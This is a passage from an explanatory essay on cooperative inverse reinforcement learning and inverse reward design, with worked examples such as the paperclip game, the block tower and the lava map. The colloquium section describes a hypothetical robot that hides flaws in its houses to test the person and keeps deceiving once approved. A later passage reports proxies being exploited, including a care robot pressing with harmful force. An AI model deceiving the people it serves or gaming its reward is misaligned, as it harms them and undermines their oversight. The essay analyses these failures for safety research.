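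This makes the game much easier to solve, but it also means that the robot takes only its posterior into a new situation. The posterior doesn't show which human model produced it. A robot that learned from a hundred walks using a good model will do the same thing in the flood as one that reached the same probabilities from ten walks using a bad model.

The coordinator is also hypothetical. An optimal pair of strategies is the best the two players could choose if they agreed on it before the human learned θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human's strategy.

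### A lesson in office supplies

Their main example is a game of two moves, in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person prefers paperclips, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth

θ·p + (1 − θ)·q

The robot starts by treating every θ as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

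The robot's inference from the first move depends on its model of the person. Suppose it expects a person to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is higher. If the person makes two staples, the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75 points, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

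A person who acts as if alone would follow a different rule. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1, so this person makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects the person to follow this rule responds to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

Suppose a person with θ = 0.49 knows how the robot will respond. Making two staples earns the person 1.02 points and leads the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each earns only 1 point but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 points on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second.

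Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the person is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The mixed option is always worth 51. It beats the staples, worth 92(1 − θ), when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and the paperclips, worth 92θ, when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). A person teaching the robot therefore makes one of each when θ is between these two values. The robot has no reason to change its responses, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell calls this a pedagogic equilibrium.

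Teaching raises the average score in this example by only about 0.27 points on a total of 69, because only 11% of people have a θ in that range. But the example undermines the usual assumption in IRL that people act as if alone, because once a robot relies on that assumption, the people it is learning from may have a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach.

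A robot that doesn't expect teaching can become overconfident. After seeing the person make one of each, it assigns probability 1 to θ = 1/2, even if the person's θ is 0.45. If it later has to choose between making 1,000 staples and 510 of each, it makes 510 of each, which is worth 40 points less to this person. No later evidence can correct the robot, because it has ruled out every other θ. A robot that expected teaching would make the same choice at first, since its posterior also has a mean of 1/2, but it could still learn from what the person did next.

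### Acting on the average reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what the robot should do once the person leaves it to work alone. It will get no more evidence, so its posterior stays the same. A plan's average score over every possible θ equals its score under the average reward, so the robot's best policy is the optimal one for the posterior mean (Theorem 2).

The average reward may not describe any person the robot considers possible. In the flood, a robot that considered the grass and wet-ground rewards equally likely scored the path −9 and the lawn −3.5. It would get the same scores for a man who minds both grass and wet ground, each half as much as in those two rewards, even though it gives such a man zero probability.

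For a feature that never varied in training, such as broken eggs, the average weight comes from the prior. Suppose the robot's prior for the weight on each broken egg is uniform between −10 and 10 and independent of its other beliefs. The mean is 0, so the robot will break six eggs to save a minute. Although it is very uncertain about eggs, it acts just like a robot that has no feature for them. With a prior between −10 and 0, the mean would be −5, and the robot would walk for up to half an hour to save six eggs. How the robot treats eggs therefore depends on the designer's guess, which no demonstration has tested.

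Uncertainty therefore doesn't make a CIRL robot careful unless one mistake would be much worse than the other, as in the flood, or the robot can still find something out. Suppose the robot meets a new kind of ground that is equally likely to be worth 5 points or −5 to cross, while going around is worth 0. If the robot works alone, its expected score is 0 whichever way it goes. If it can ask the man but loses 1 point by asking, its expected score is 1.5, because half the time it will learn that crossing is worth 5, and otherwise it will go around.

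### Signals that depend on a shared code

The man could also answer this question in advance. Hadfield-Menell describes a training environment in which one kind of ground never varies, so the routes' scores carry no information about it. The person is equally likely to like or dislike this ground, and can demonstrate more than one equally good route. If the person picks a route at random and the robot ignores the choice, the robot later has to guess whether the person likes the ground. If both instead treat the left-hand route as a sign of liking the ground and the right-hand route as a sign of disliking it, the robot is right every time, and they average 2.5 points with the numbers above.

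Both arrangements are equilibria. Without a code, neither the person nor the robot can gain by changing strategy alone, because the person chooses at random and the robot ignores the choice. The opposite code, in which left means dislike, works just as well. If the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot crosses exactly when it should go around, and they average −2.5, which is worse than having no code.

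When people act as if alone, a robot cannot learn from their behaviour how much weight they give to a feature that never varied. A code that assigns meanings to actions can communicate that weight, but it adds an assumption about the person's values that the demonstrations cannot confirm. Computing an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, doesn't solve this problem, because the robot also has to know which optimal pair the person has in mind.

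### Three people who do not play their part

Soon after Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL, researchers at a colloquium series of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, looked for cases where it would fail. They assumed the robot had a correct model of the world and a prior that included the best reward function. They accepted that the robot would learn the right reward from people who are noisily rational or slightly biased, but they described three hypothetical people who would mislead it.

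The first person has circular preferences. When offered two options, this person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, the person picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3. The robot decides which options to offer and considers two reward functions equally likely. A is worth 0 under both. B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 under the first, while B is worth 5 and C is worth 10 under the second. The robot loses 1 point if it offers all three options.

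A robot that expects optimal choices will offer B and C, because it expects the person to take whichever is worth 10. Offering all three would earn 9, and offering a pair that included A would earn 7.5 on average. The person takes B, and the robot strongly favours the first reward. If it had offered all three, the person would have taken C half the time and B a third of the time, so the evidence would more often have pointed to the second reward. What the robot learns depends on which options it offers, and it has no reason to offer a different set.

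The second person wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle and needs a hint. The robot could solve the puzzle, but giving a hint has a small downside. The robot assumes the person is an optimal player, who would find the solution unaided if they wanted it, so it doesn't give a hint. The person gives up. The robot concludes that the person didn't want to solve the puzzle, and it now has even less reason to help.

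In the third case, the robot builds houses, and the person either approves each house or has it torn down. When the robot builds openly, 80% of its houses are flawless and the person can see the flaws in the rest. When it builds deceptively, it hides every flaw. The robot does not know how the person feels about deception.

| Points for each house | Person hates deception | Person loves deception |
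|---|---|---|
| Open house, approved | 10 | 10 |
| Deceptive house, approved | −100 | 11 |
| Either house, rejected | 0 | 0 |

An optimal player who hates deception would reject a deceptive house, so the robot does not expect to lose 100 points. Starting from even odds, it expects 5.5 points from a deceptive house and 8 from an open one. If it has only one or two houses to build, it builds openly. With three or more, it does better to build a deceptive house first as a test. If the person rejects that house, the robot builds openly from then on, for 8 points a house. If the person approves it, the robot keeps deceiving, for 11.

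The real person cannot see the flaws and approves the house. The robot becomes certain that the person loves deception and builds more deceptive houses. If the person hates deception, each one loses 100 points.

In all three cases, the robot mistakenly treats whatever the person does as optimal play for some reward, and then finds a reward that fits. This can happen even if the robot's model of the world correctly predicts the person's behaviour. A robot that knows the person will take B over C, whatever B and C are worth, should learn nothing from seeing that choice. But a robot that follows the CIRL solution interprets the choice as an optimal player's, even when it knows the person isn't one.

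A robot with a single consistent model would not contradict itself in this way. In the forum discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, one participant answers a related criticism by arguing that such a robot would never set out to manipulate its own evidence. If it knows that its actions influence what a person says, it will allow for that influence when it interprets their words, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to try to manipulate them. The participant sees two exceptions. A designer might dictate how the robot updates its beliefs without giving it a model of the person, or might give it a model in which its own actions change what the person wants. The colloquium's robot seems to fit the first exception.

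This reply rules out deliberate manipulation, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A robot that actually expects the person to play optimally would build the first deceptive house as a genuine test, and it would draw the same conclusion from the person's approval.

### A more realistic human model

An obvious fix is to plan for how people actually behave. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argue that value alignment needs rich mathematical models of human cognition as well as game theory. They solve the CIRL game using established models of how people make decisions and reason about other minds. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) offer a method that works with many models of human behavior.

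The coordinator's choice is hard to compute because it must include a rule that gives the human's action for every possible reward θ. If each player has four actions and there are ten possible rewards, there are 4¹⁰ such rules, and about 4.2 million combinations of a rule and a robot action at every step.

Malik and colleagues can avoid most of this work because the human already knows θ and can see the state. Once the robot has a plan for responding to each human action, it is easy to calculate the action's Q-value for a person with a given θ. The Q-value is the total reward to expect if the person takes the action now and the robot then follows its plan. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, fills in the human's best action for each θ, and searches only over the robot's four actions. They prove that the resulting policy is still optimal, and they used the method on simulated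 cooking tasks that were too large for the older approach.

The calculation doesn't require the human to take the best action. Malik and colleagues replace the best action with a probability for each action, which depends on the Q-values. For a noisily rational person,

P(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, aᴴ; θ))

The robot then uses the same model of an imperfect person for planning and learning, which removes the inconsistency identified in the colloquium. The person can still teach the robot, because the Q-values reflect the robot's future responses.

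In return, the designer has to know how the person's actions depend on the Q-values, and the actions must depend on θ only through those values. The three people from the colloquium don't fit this description well. One makes circular pairwise choices, which someone who tends to pick the better of two options cannot do, because the values would have to be circular too. For the puzzle, the designer would have to remove "solve it" from the actions available without a hint, which requires knowing what the person is unable to do. The house buyer cannot see the flaws, but the method assumes that the human sees the whole state. A designer could write a better model for each of these people, but would first have to notice what was wrong with the old one.

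The robot can't fill this gap by observation alone, because watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The generalised update still needs a value assumption about human behaviour, but designers can replace one human model with another without giving up the method.

### How much one action can teach

A robot can also fail with a person who never makes a mistake, if it expects too little from their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building task that starts with two stacked blocks. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

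Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability of b, and assumes that the person builds perfectly but as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has only one good move, which is to build at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape has two good moves and chooses each half the time. If the person builds at the side, the robot's posterior for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

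Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. In general, if an action is one of k best moves for one goal and one of m best moves for another, seeing it multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by m/k. Here k = 1 and m = 2, so the odds double. Raising the robot's estimate of the person's rationality cannot raise the posterior further, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

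With b = 0.2, the posterior is 1/3. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If the person builds on top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side. They end up with the tall shape either way. This holds whenever b is below 1/3, because the posterior then stays below 1/2.

The person would eventually convince the robot if they could keep starting again, since each new attempt doubles the odds. This would take three attempts from b = 0.2 and seven from b = 0.01. But after many mistakes the person can't try again. The ceiling also makes earlier learning hard to undo. A robot that has spent months with someone who builds tall shapes will have a small b, and when that person wants a wide one, it will overrule the clearest signal they can give.

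Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects people to teach. It first models a simpler robot, which assumes that people act as if alone and sometimes picks a worse move. It then models a person who knows how the simpler robot reacts. If this person wants the wide shape, they do clearly better to build at the side, which is correct in itself and makes a second side block more likely. If they want the tall shape, they do better to build on top, because the simpler robot can then infer the goal and will usually add the side block. Since each goal has a different best move, the real robot can tell from one block which shape a perfectly rational teacher wants, whatever the robot's prior.

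They prove that this strategy is optimal when every goal has its own signal and no signal lowers the person's reward. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because θ can take infinitely many values and teaching lowered the person's reward by 0.02 points. The strategy also depends on people being fairly reliable. With b = 0.2 and the simpler robot's own β set to 1, their formulas give a posterior of 0.71 after a side block if the person's β is 5, but only 0.31 if it is 1.

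It is less clear what happens with people who are not teaching. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, so the robot's prior of 0.2 is accurate, and nobody makes mistakes. This is how often they would end up with the wrong shape:

| | People act as if alone | People teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes people act as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

The 40% comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The second robot takes this as a request for the wide shape. With these numbers, expecting people to teach reduces mistakes only if more than half of them do.

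Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern that such robots are more sensitive to errors in their model of the human, but argue that their robot gives people more control even when its model is wrong. Anyone who learns the code can get either shape from it, whereas no move gets the wide shape from the first robot. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses every day, but a weaker one for a robot they encounter once or in an emergency, when they have had no chance to learn the code.

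### What practice can achieve

Perhaps a person and a robot could work out a code through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse a person and an assistant who play the same game for many rounds. In each round, the person wants something and takes an action. What they want may change between rounds. The assistant sees the action but not what the person wants, and responds. Both then see the reward, which makes the assistant's job easier than in the original CIRL game, where the robot learns only from states and actions.

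Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of strategy, the total shortfall grows only as about √T.

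They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms using random choices could solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard. The difficulty arises when there are more wants than signals. Suppose a person has 30 buttons and 1,000 possible wants, and each thing the assistant can do satisfies some of those wants. The players have to assign one response to each button so that the 30 responses satisfy as many wants as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result is hard in the worst case even for someone who knows all the wants in advance, so better data about the person would not remove the limit. Many real games may be easier than the worst case.

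The guarantee allows wants to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Without that restriction, the pair can keep falling behind the best fixed code by a constant average amount per round, however long they practise. With three possible wants and two signals, the best fixed code is right in at least two rounds out of three. An opponent who chooses each want after studying the earlier rounds can hold the players to one in two, so they score at least 1/6 of a point less per round on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose tastes shift because of what an assistant shows them or does for them, which may happen even though real people don't choose their wants to defeat it.

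## How inverse reward design reasons about situations the designer did not foresee

In CIRL, a robot learns what a person wants by observing the person's actions. More often, designers write down a reward function, which may be wrong in situations they did not foresee.

Suppose an engineer, Alice, is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot behaves well on every map she tries. Then it starts work somewhere with lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, and the shortest route crosses it, so the robot drives into the lava and is destroyed.

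Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this story to introduce IRD. None of Alice's maps had any lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on them as the reward she wrote. A robot that knows which maps she used can infer that her reward is no evidence of whether she wants it to avoid lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" also describes a version of the lava example that is closer to real engineering. Alice trains a classifier to recognise the types of terrain she expects, and bases the reward on its output. Lava is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier gives a meaningless output and lava gets an arbitrary reward.

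### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer has in mind but cannot write down perfectly
- M, the training environment, which is an MDP without a reward function
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot takes each route in M if it follows a given proxy

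The designer's task is to choose a proxy that makes the robot do well in M according to the true reward. Singh and colleagues, who first defined this problem, studied limited agents, which may perform better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. In IRD, the proxy differs from the true reward because the designer is limited and makes mistakes.

Inverse reward design is the same problem from the robot's side. The robot knows the training environment, the agent model, the proxy rewards the designer could have written, and which one the designer chose. It also has a set of possible true rewards and must infer which one the designer had in mind.

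Inverse reward design resembles inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), except that the evidence is a reward function rather than a demonstration. A reward function can be easier to provide. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody could operate it by controlling each motor directly, but a person can write down a goal for the arm and let a planner find the movements.

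### From a proxy to a belief about the true reward

IRD assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy reward when the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the true reward.

To write this as a formula, let v be the proxy's weights and w a candidate for the true weights. The robot first works out how it would behave in M if it followed v. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it as a noisily rational agent that takes a route ξ with probability proportional to exp(v·φ(ξ)). Averaging the features φ(ξ) over all routes, weighted by these probabilities, gives φ̄(v), the features the designer could expect from this proxy.

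If the true weights are w, that behaviour is worth w·φ̄(v) to the designer. The designer is also noisily rational, so

P(v | w, M) = exp(β·w·φ̄(v)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ̄(v′)) over every proxy v′ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ̄(v)) / Z(w)

Suppose the man with the shopping robot writes it a reward. He has to choose between a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the path, and one that ignores grass, which sends it across the lawn. He chooses the first. With β = 1 and even odds to start with, the robot becomes 86% sure that he dislikes grass, the same probability it reached after watching him walk home along the path once.

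The two results match because IRD treats a proxy as evidence only about what behaviour is good in the training environment. If the robot always takes the best route, it learns no more from a grass penalty of 50 than from a penalty of 1, because it follows the path under either.

The inference also depends on what else the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". Similarly, if the designer had only one proxy available, the robot could learn nothing from the designer's choice of it.

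### The parameter β and the normalising constant

In IRD, β measures how reliably designers choose good proxies. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), who extended the method in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, warn that designers of real systems may have to tune β. The robot wastes information if β is too low and can infer too much from a designer's mistakes if it is too high.

The normalising constant Z(w) is the hard part to compute. In most uses of Bayes' rule, this constant is the same for every hypothesis and can be ignored. Here it changes with w, and leaving it out would favour rewards that give everything a high score. For example, any proxy would score highly under a reward that gave 1,000 points just for getting home. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this by comparing the chosen proxy with the alternatives under the same reward.

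To calculate Z(w) exactly, the robot has to work out how it would behave under every possible proxy, which means solving a separate planning problem for each. With six features and ten possible values for each weight, there are a million problems to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to approximate Z(w).

In the first method, the robot uses a random sample of proxies instead of the full set. It solves the planning problem once for each sampled proxy and stores the resulting features, which it can reuse for every w. Adding the candidate w itself to the sample helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one w produces.

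The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

The robot then runs ordinary IRL as though it had seen β demonstrations with the average features φ̄(v). In the shopping example with β = 2, the exact formula makes the robot 98% sure that the man dislikes grass, and the approximation makes it 97% sure, the same as after two walks.

### What the robot can conclude about lava

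On a map without lava, every route crosses zero lava cells, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in w·φ̄(v) and in every term of Z(w). Like the weight on broken eggs, it drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the robot's posterior for it is the same as its prior.

This is the partial identifiability problem again, but an IRD robot accounts for it. A robot that follows the proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 because Alice left it out, whereas an IRD robot still treats every lava weight that its prior allowed as possible.

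The same calculation can also leave out a penalty the designer intended. Suppose Alice does think of lava and writes a penalty of 100 for it, but still tests the robot only on maps without lava. The penalty doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in training, so it doesn't change the result of the calculation. To communicate the penalty, she has to include a training map on which it changes what the robot does.

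IRD can also help when the robot has only partial information about a new situation. In another example from the paper, two sensors agree about every cell in training, and the proxy reward uses only the first. The robot later meets a new kind of cell that looks like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive there, but an IRD robot also considers a reward based on the second sensor, because it would have worked just as well in training. If the robot plans for the worse of the two possibilities, it will go to a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

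### Lava, gold and the price of caution

The robot still needs a rule for choosing actions based on the posterior. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point, and it thinks a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. It can take a 4-step route that crosses one lava cell, or an 8-step detour that avoids it.

| Value of the lava cell | 4-step route | 8-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
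| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

If the robot maximises the average reward, it drives through the lava, as it would if it followed Alice's proxy literally. A CIRL robot working alone would do the same, because it also maximises its average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with risk-averse planning, which judges each action by the worse of the plausible rewards. The detour has the better worst case, so the robot avoids the lava. In their simulations, robots using this combination entered lava less often than robots following the proxy.

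If the lava were instead a pot of gold that Alice valued at +10, the robot would still take the detour, because it has never seen gold either and its beliefs and calculation would be the same. It would score −8 when it could have scored 6. In this example, caution gains 6 points if the new thing is as bad as the robot plans for, but loses 4 if it is harmless and 14 if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

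With a more pessimistic prior, such as −100, 0 and +10, even a robot that maximises the average would avoid the lava. But that protection would come from the designer's untested guess, as with the broken eggs.

In practice, the robot plans for the worst of a set of reward functions drawn at random from its posterior. If it draws only five, there is a 13% chance that none of them gives lava a negative value, and the robot then drives through the lava. Drawing more makes the robot more cautious, because a larger set is more likely to include extreme rewards.

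The robot can look for the worst case over a whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of swamp, and the robot is uncertain between two reward functions, one that gives lava −10 and swamp +10 and another that gives the reverse. Over the whole route, the two cells total 0 under either function. If the robot looks for the worst case at each step, it counts both cells as −10, because it can use a different reward function for each cell.

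Judging each step separately is more pessimistic than judging whole routes, but it worked better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests. They think this is because the robot works from a limited sample of possible rewards. When it judges whole routes, a single sampled reward has to give every new terrain a bad value at once. With three unrelated new terrains, each with a one-in-three chance of being bad, only one sample in 27 would do so on average. When the robot judges each step, the bad value for each terrain can come from a different sample.

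A more recent method does without a prior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, a way of behaving that the designer already has. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy in the situations this policy visits, and plan for the worst reward that fits. After standardising the rewards, they show that a policy's worst-case score is

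ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − m²)

where m is its average proxy reward and χ² measures how far the situations it visits differ from those of the reference policy. If ρ is close to 1, the robot mostly trusts the proxy. As ρ falls, straying from familiar situations costs more.

This formula applies only where the reference policy sometimes goes. Anywhere else, the worst-case reward has no lower limit, because the correlation does not constrain it. If the reference policy never touches lava or gold, the robot should take any detour, however long, to avoid either one. The prior in the lava example avoids this problem only because someone set the lowest possible reward at −10.

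### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Rewards are relative, so adding 100 points to the score of every route leaves a person's preferences the same. It also doesn't affect a robot that maximises the average score, but it can change what a robot does if the robot plans for the worst case.

Suppose the robot measures every score relative to that of the shorter route. That route now scores 0 whatever lava is worth, while the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. The detour's worst case is −14, so the robot takes the shorter route through the lava. Its choice has reversed even though its beliefs and planning rule haven't changed.

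The posterior doesn't determine the reward's zero point. Every route in Alice's training maps reaches the target, so the weight on reaching the target cancels out and can take any value the prior allows. One sampled reward may then give every route a score 100 points lower than the others do. That reward would always be the worst case, and the rest would have no influence on the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell explains that the arbitrary shifts would balance out under perfect inference, but usually don't with a limited sample.

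The solution is to subtract a reference score from each sampled reward before comparing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- **The starting state.** Every reward gives the robot's initial position the same score. When the robot is very unsure, it tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** Every reward gives the same score to the average features the robot would have produced in training, φ̄(v). When unsure, the robot tries to reproduce those features.
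- **The other available routes.** The reference is log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), summed over all routes. This favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every reward.

In the lava example, the robot's choice depends on the reference. Alice's starting state and her training routes contain no lava, so with either as the reference, the robot subtracts the same amount whatever lava is worth and still takes the detour. The third reference gives approximately these results:

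| Value of the lava cell | 4-step route | 8-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| +10 | 0 | −14 |

The worst case is now −6 for the shorter route and −14 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. These numbers are almost the same as the losses compared under Lazzati and Metelli's rule. The robot would also cross under that rule, because it would lose more reward by missing a treasure than by touching something harmful.

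In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the training reference performed best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like those from training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation. Staying still, for example, is sensible in front of lava but not in the middle of a motorway.

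### What inverse reward design takes for granted

IRD treats the proxy's weights with suspicion, but it makes value assumptions of its own.

The robot needs an accurate list of the situations the designer considered. Suppose its list of training maps wrongly includes a map that Alice never looked at, with the two routes from the lava example. Her proxy would send the robot through the lava on that map, so the robot mistakes her oversight for a deliberate choice and treats it as strong evidence that lava is safe. If β = 1 and Alice chose between one proxy that crosses the lava and one that avoids it, the probability that lava is worth −10 drops from 33% to about 0.1%.

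IRD also assumes that the set of rewards the robot considers includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are linear in features, and warn that this would probably fail if the features were colours. Suppose the robot describes each terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. Dirt is (0.6, 0.3, 0) and worth 0.1, while grass is (0, 0.5, 0) and worth −0.2. A linear reward that fits both values must give green a weight of −0.4 and red a weight of about 0.37. Pure red lava then scores about 0.37, higher than dirt. A robot that had learned the values of dirt and grass exactly would have no uncertainty left about lava, so risk-averse planning would not help. A linear reward that fits dirt and grass also cannot give a yellow target (1, 1, 0) the high value it should have.

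A richer set of rewards doesn't help if the features leave out what matters. If lava looks exactly like dirt to the robot's sensors, every reward in the set gives lava and dirt the same value, so the robot will be as confident about lava as about dirt. The robot arm that had no feature for distance to the table failed for the same reason.

IRD also assumes that designers make mistakes at random, and that a mistake is exponentially less likely the more true reward it loses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a relatively simple model and say that future work should allow for systematic errors.

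There is good evidence that designers make systematic errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They could check nine of the reward functions in detail, and seven of these scored crashing halfway through a drive higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was written for a racing game. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts typically judge how good each action is in each state on its own. A reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward, so if every step forward earns a point, a car may do best by driving in circles.

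IRD can cope with some of these errors. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers added rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which could stop a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. If no such pedestrian appeared in training, an IRD robot would also consider rewards that produce the same driving in training but allow the car to move over.

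Errors that show up in the training environment are harder for IRD to handle. If a proxy makes a car drive recklessly in training and the designer keeps it anyway, an IRD robot infers that the designer probably accepts the risk. But the designer may not have noticed the recklessness, or may have tested the proxy on a car that was still learning. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car learned to drive acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final car for longer than the ones they tested, so it may exploit the reward in ways nobody saw. To account for this, IRD's agent model would have to describe the cars the designers watched.

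Language models now write many of these proxies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best ones. (The paper also abbreviates this process as IRD, but it is not inverse reward design.) A robot using inverse reward design could have an exact record of the training environment, since it is a simulation. But a high score there doesn't guarantee good behaviour. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The paper's raters watched videos and had trouble judging tasks that depend on such forces. If designers choose proxies by watching videos, a robot using inverse reward design may infer that they don't mind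 how hard it presses.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

A single proxy has to work in every training environment at once, which can be frustrating to achieve. A change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

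P(w | v₁ … v_N) ∝ P(w) · P(v₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(v_N | w, M_N)

A robot arm in a home has to keep away from walls, give fragile objects more room and stay a comfortable distance from people. The designer can write one proxy reward for a room containing vases, and later another for a room containing a person. These proxies can contradict each other or use different scales, because the method considers only the behaviour they produce. In user studies, designing rewards separately helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

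Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are unrelated. Suppose a designer's bad habit makes each of five proxies favour a wrong reward by odds of 2 to 1. The robot multiplies these into odds of 32 to 1 and becomes 97% sure of the wrong reward. If the habit explains all five proxies, they are one piece of evidence, and the robot should be only 67% sure. Ratner and colleagues also have the robot maximise the average reward, so it isn't cautious about anything missing from all the environments.

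In active IRD, the robot can also ask questions. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the best option is a $7 non-stop flight, and she adjusts the reward until the assistant picks it. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys her one. Ordinary IRD would not reveal her preference against overnight flights, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

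In active IRD, the assistant shows Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. Here it offers two that ignore stopovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the $7 flight than either of these, but she prefers the daytime flight to the overnight one, so the assistant learns that she is willing to pay more to avoid flying overnight.

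Comparisons between second-best options can reveal much more than a single choice of the best. If a perfectly rational designer compares five rewards that lead to different behaviour in pairs, the robot can learn which of 120 possible rankings is correct, whereas picking the best reward has only 5 possible outcomes. Offering the designer a small set of rewards also makes Z(w) easy to calculate, because the sum includes only those rewards.

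To choose a question, the robot calculates how much it expects to learn about the true reward:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the true reward were known

The subtraction removes questions that Alice would find hard to answer. When the robot thinks her two possible answers are equally likely, it learns one bit if she would know which was right, and nothing if she would have to choose at random. In another type of question, Alice sets the weights of one or a few features, and the robot fixes the others at values that make her answer as informative as possible.

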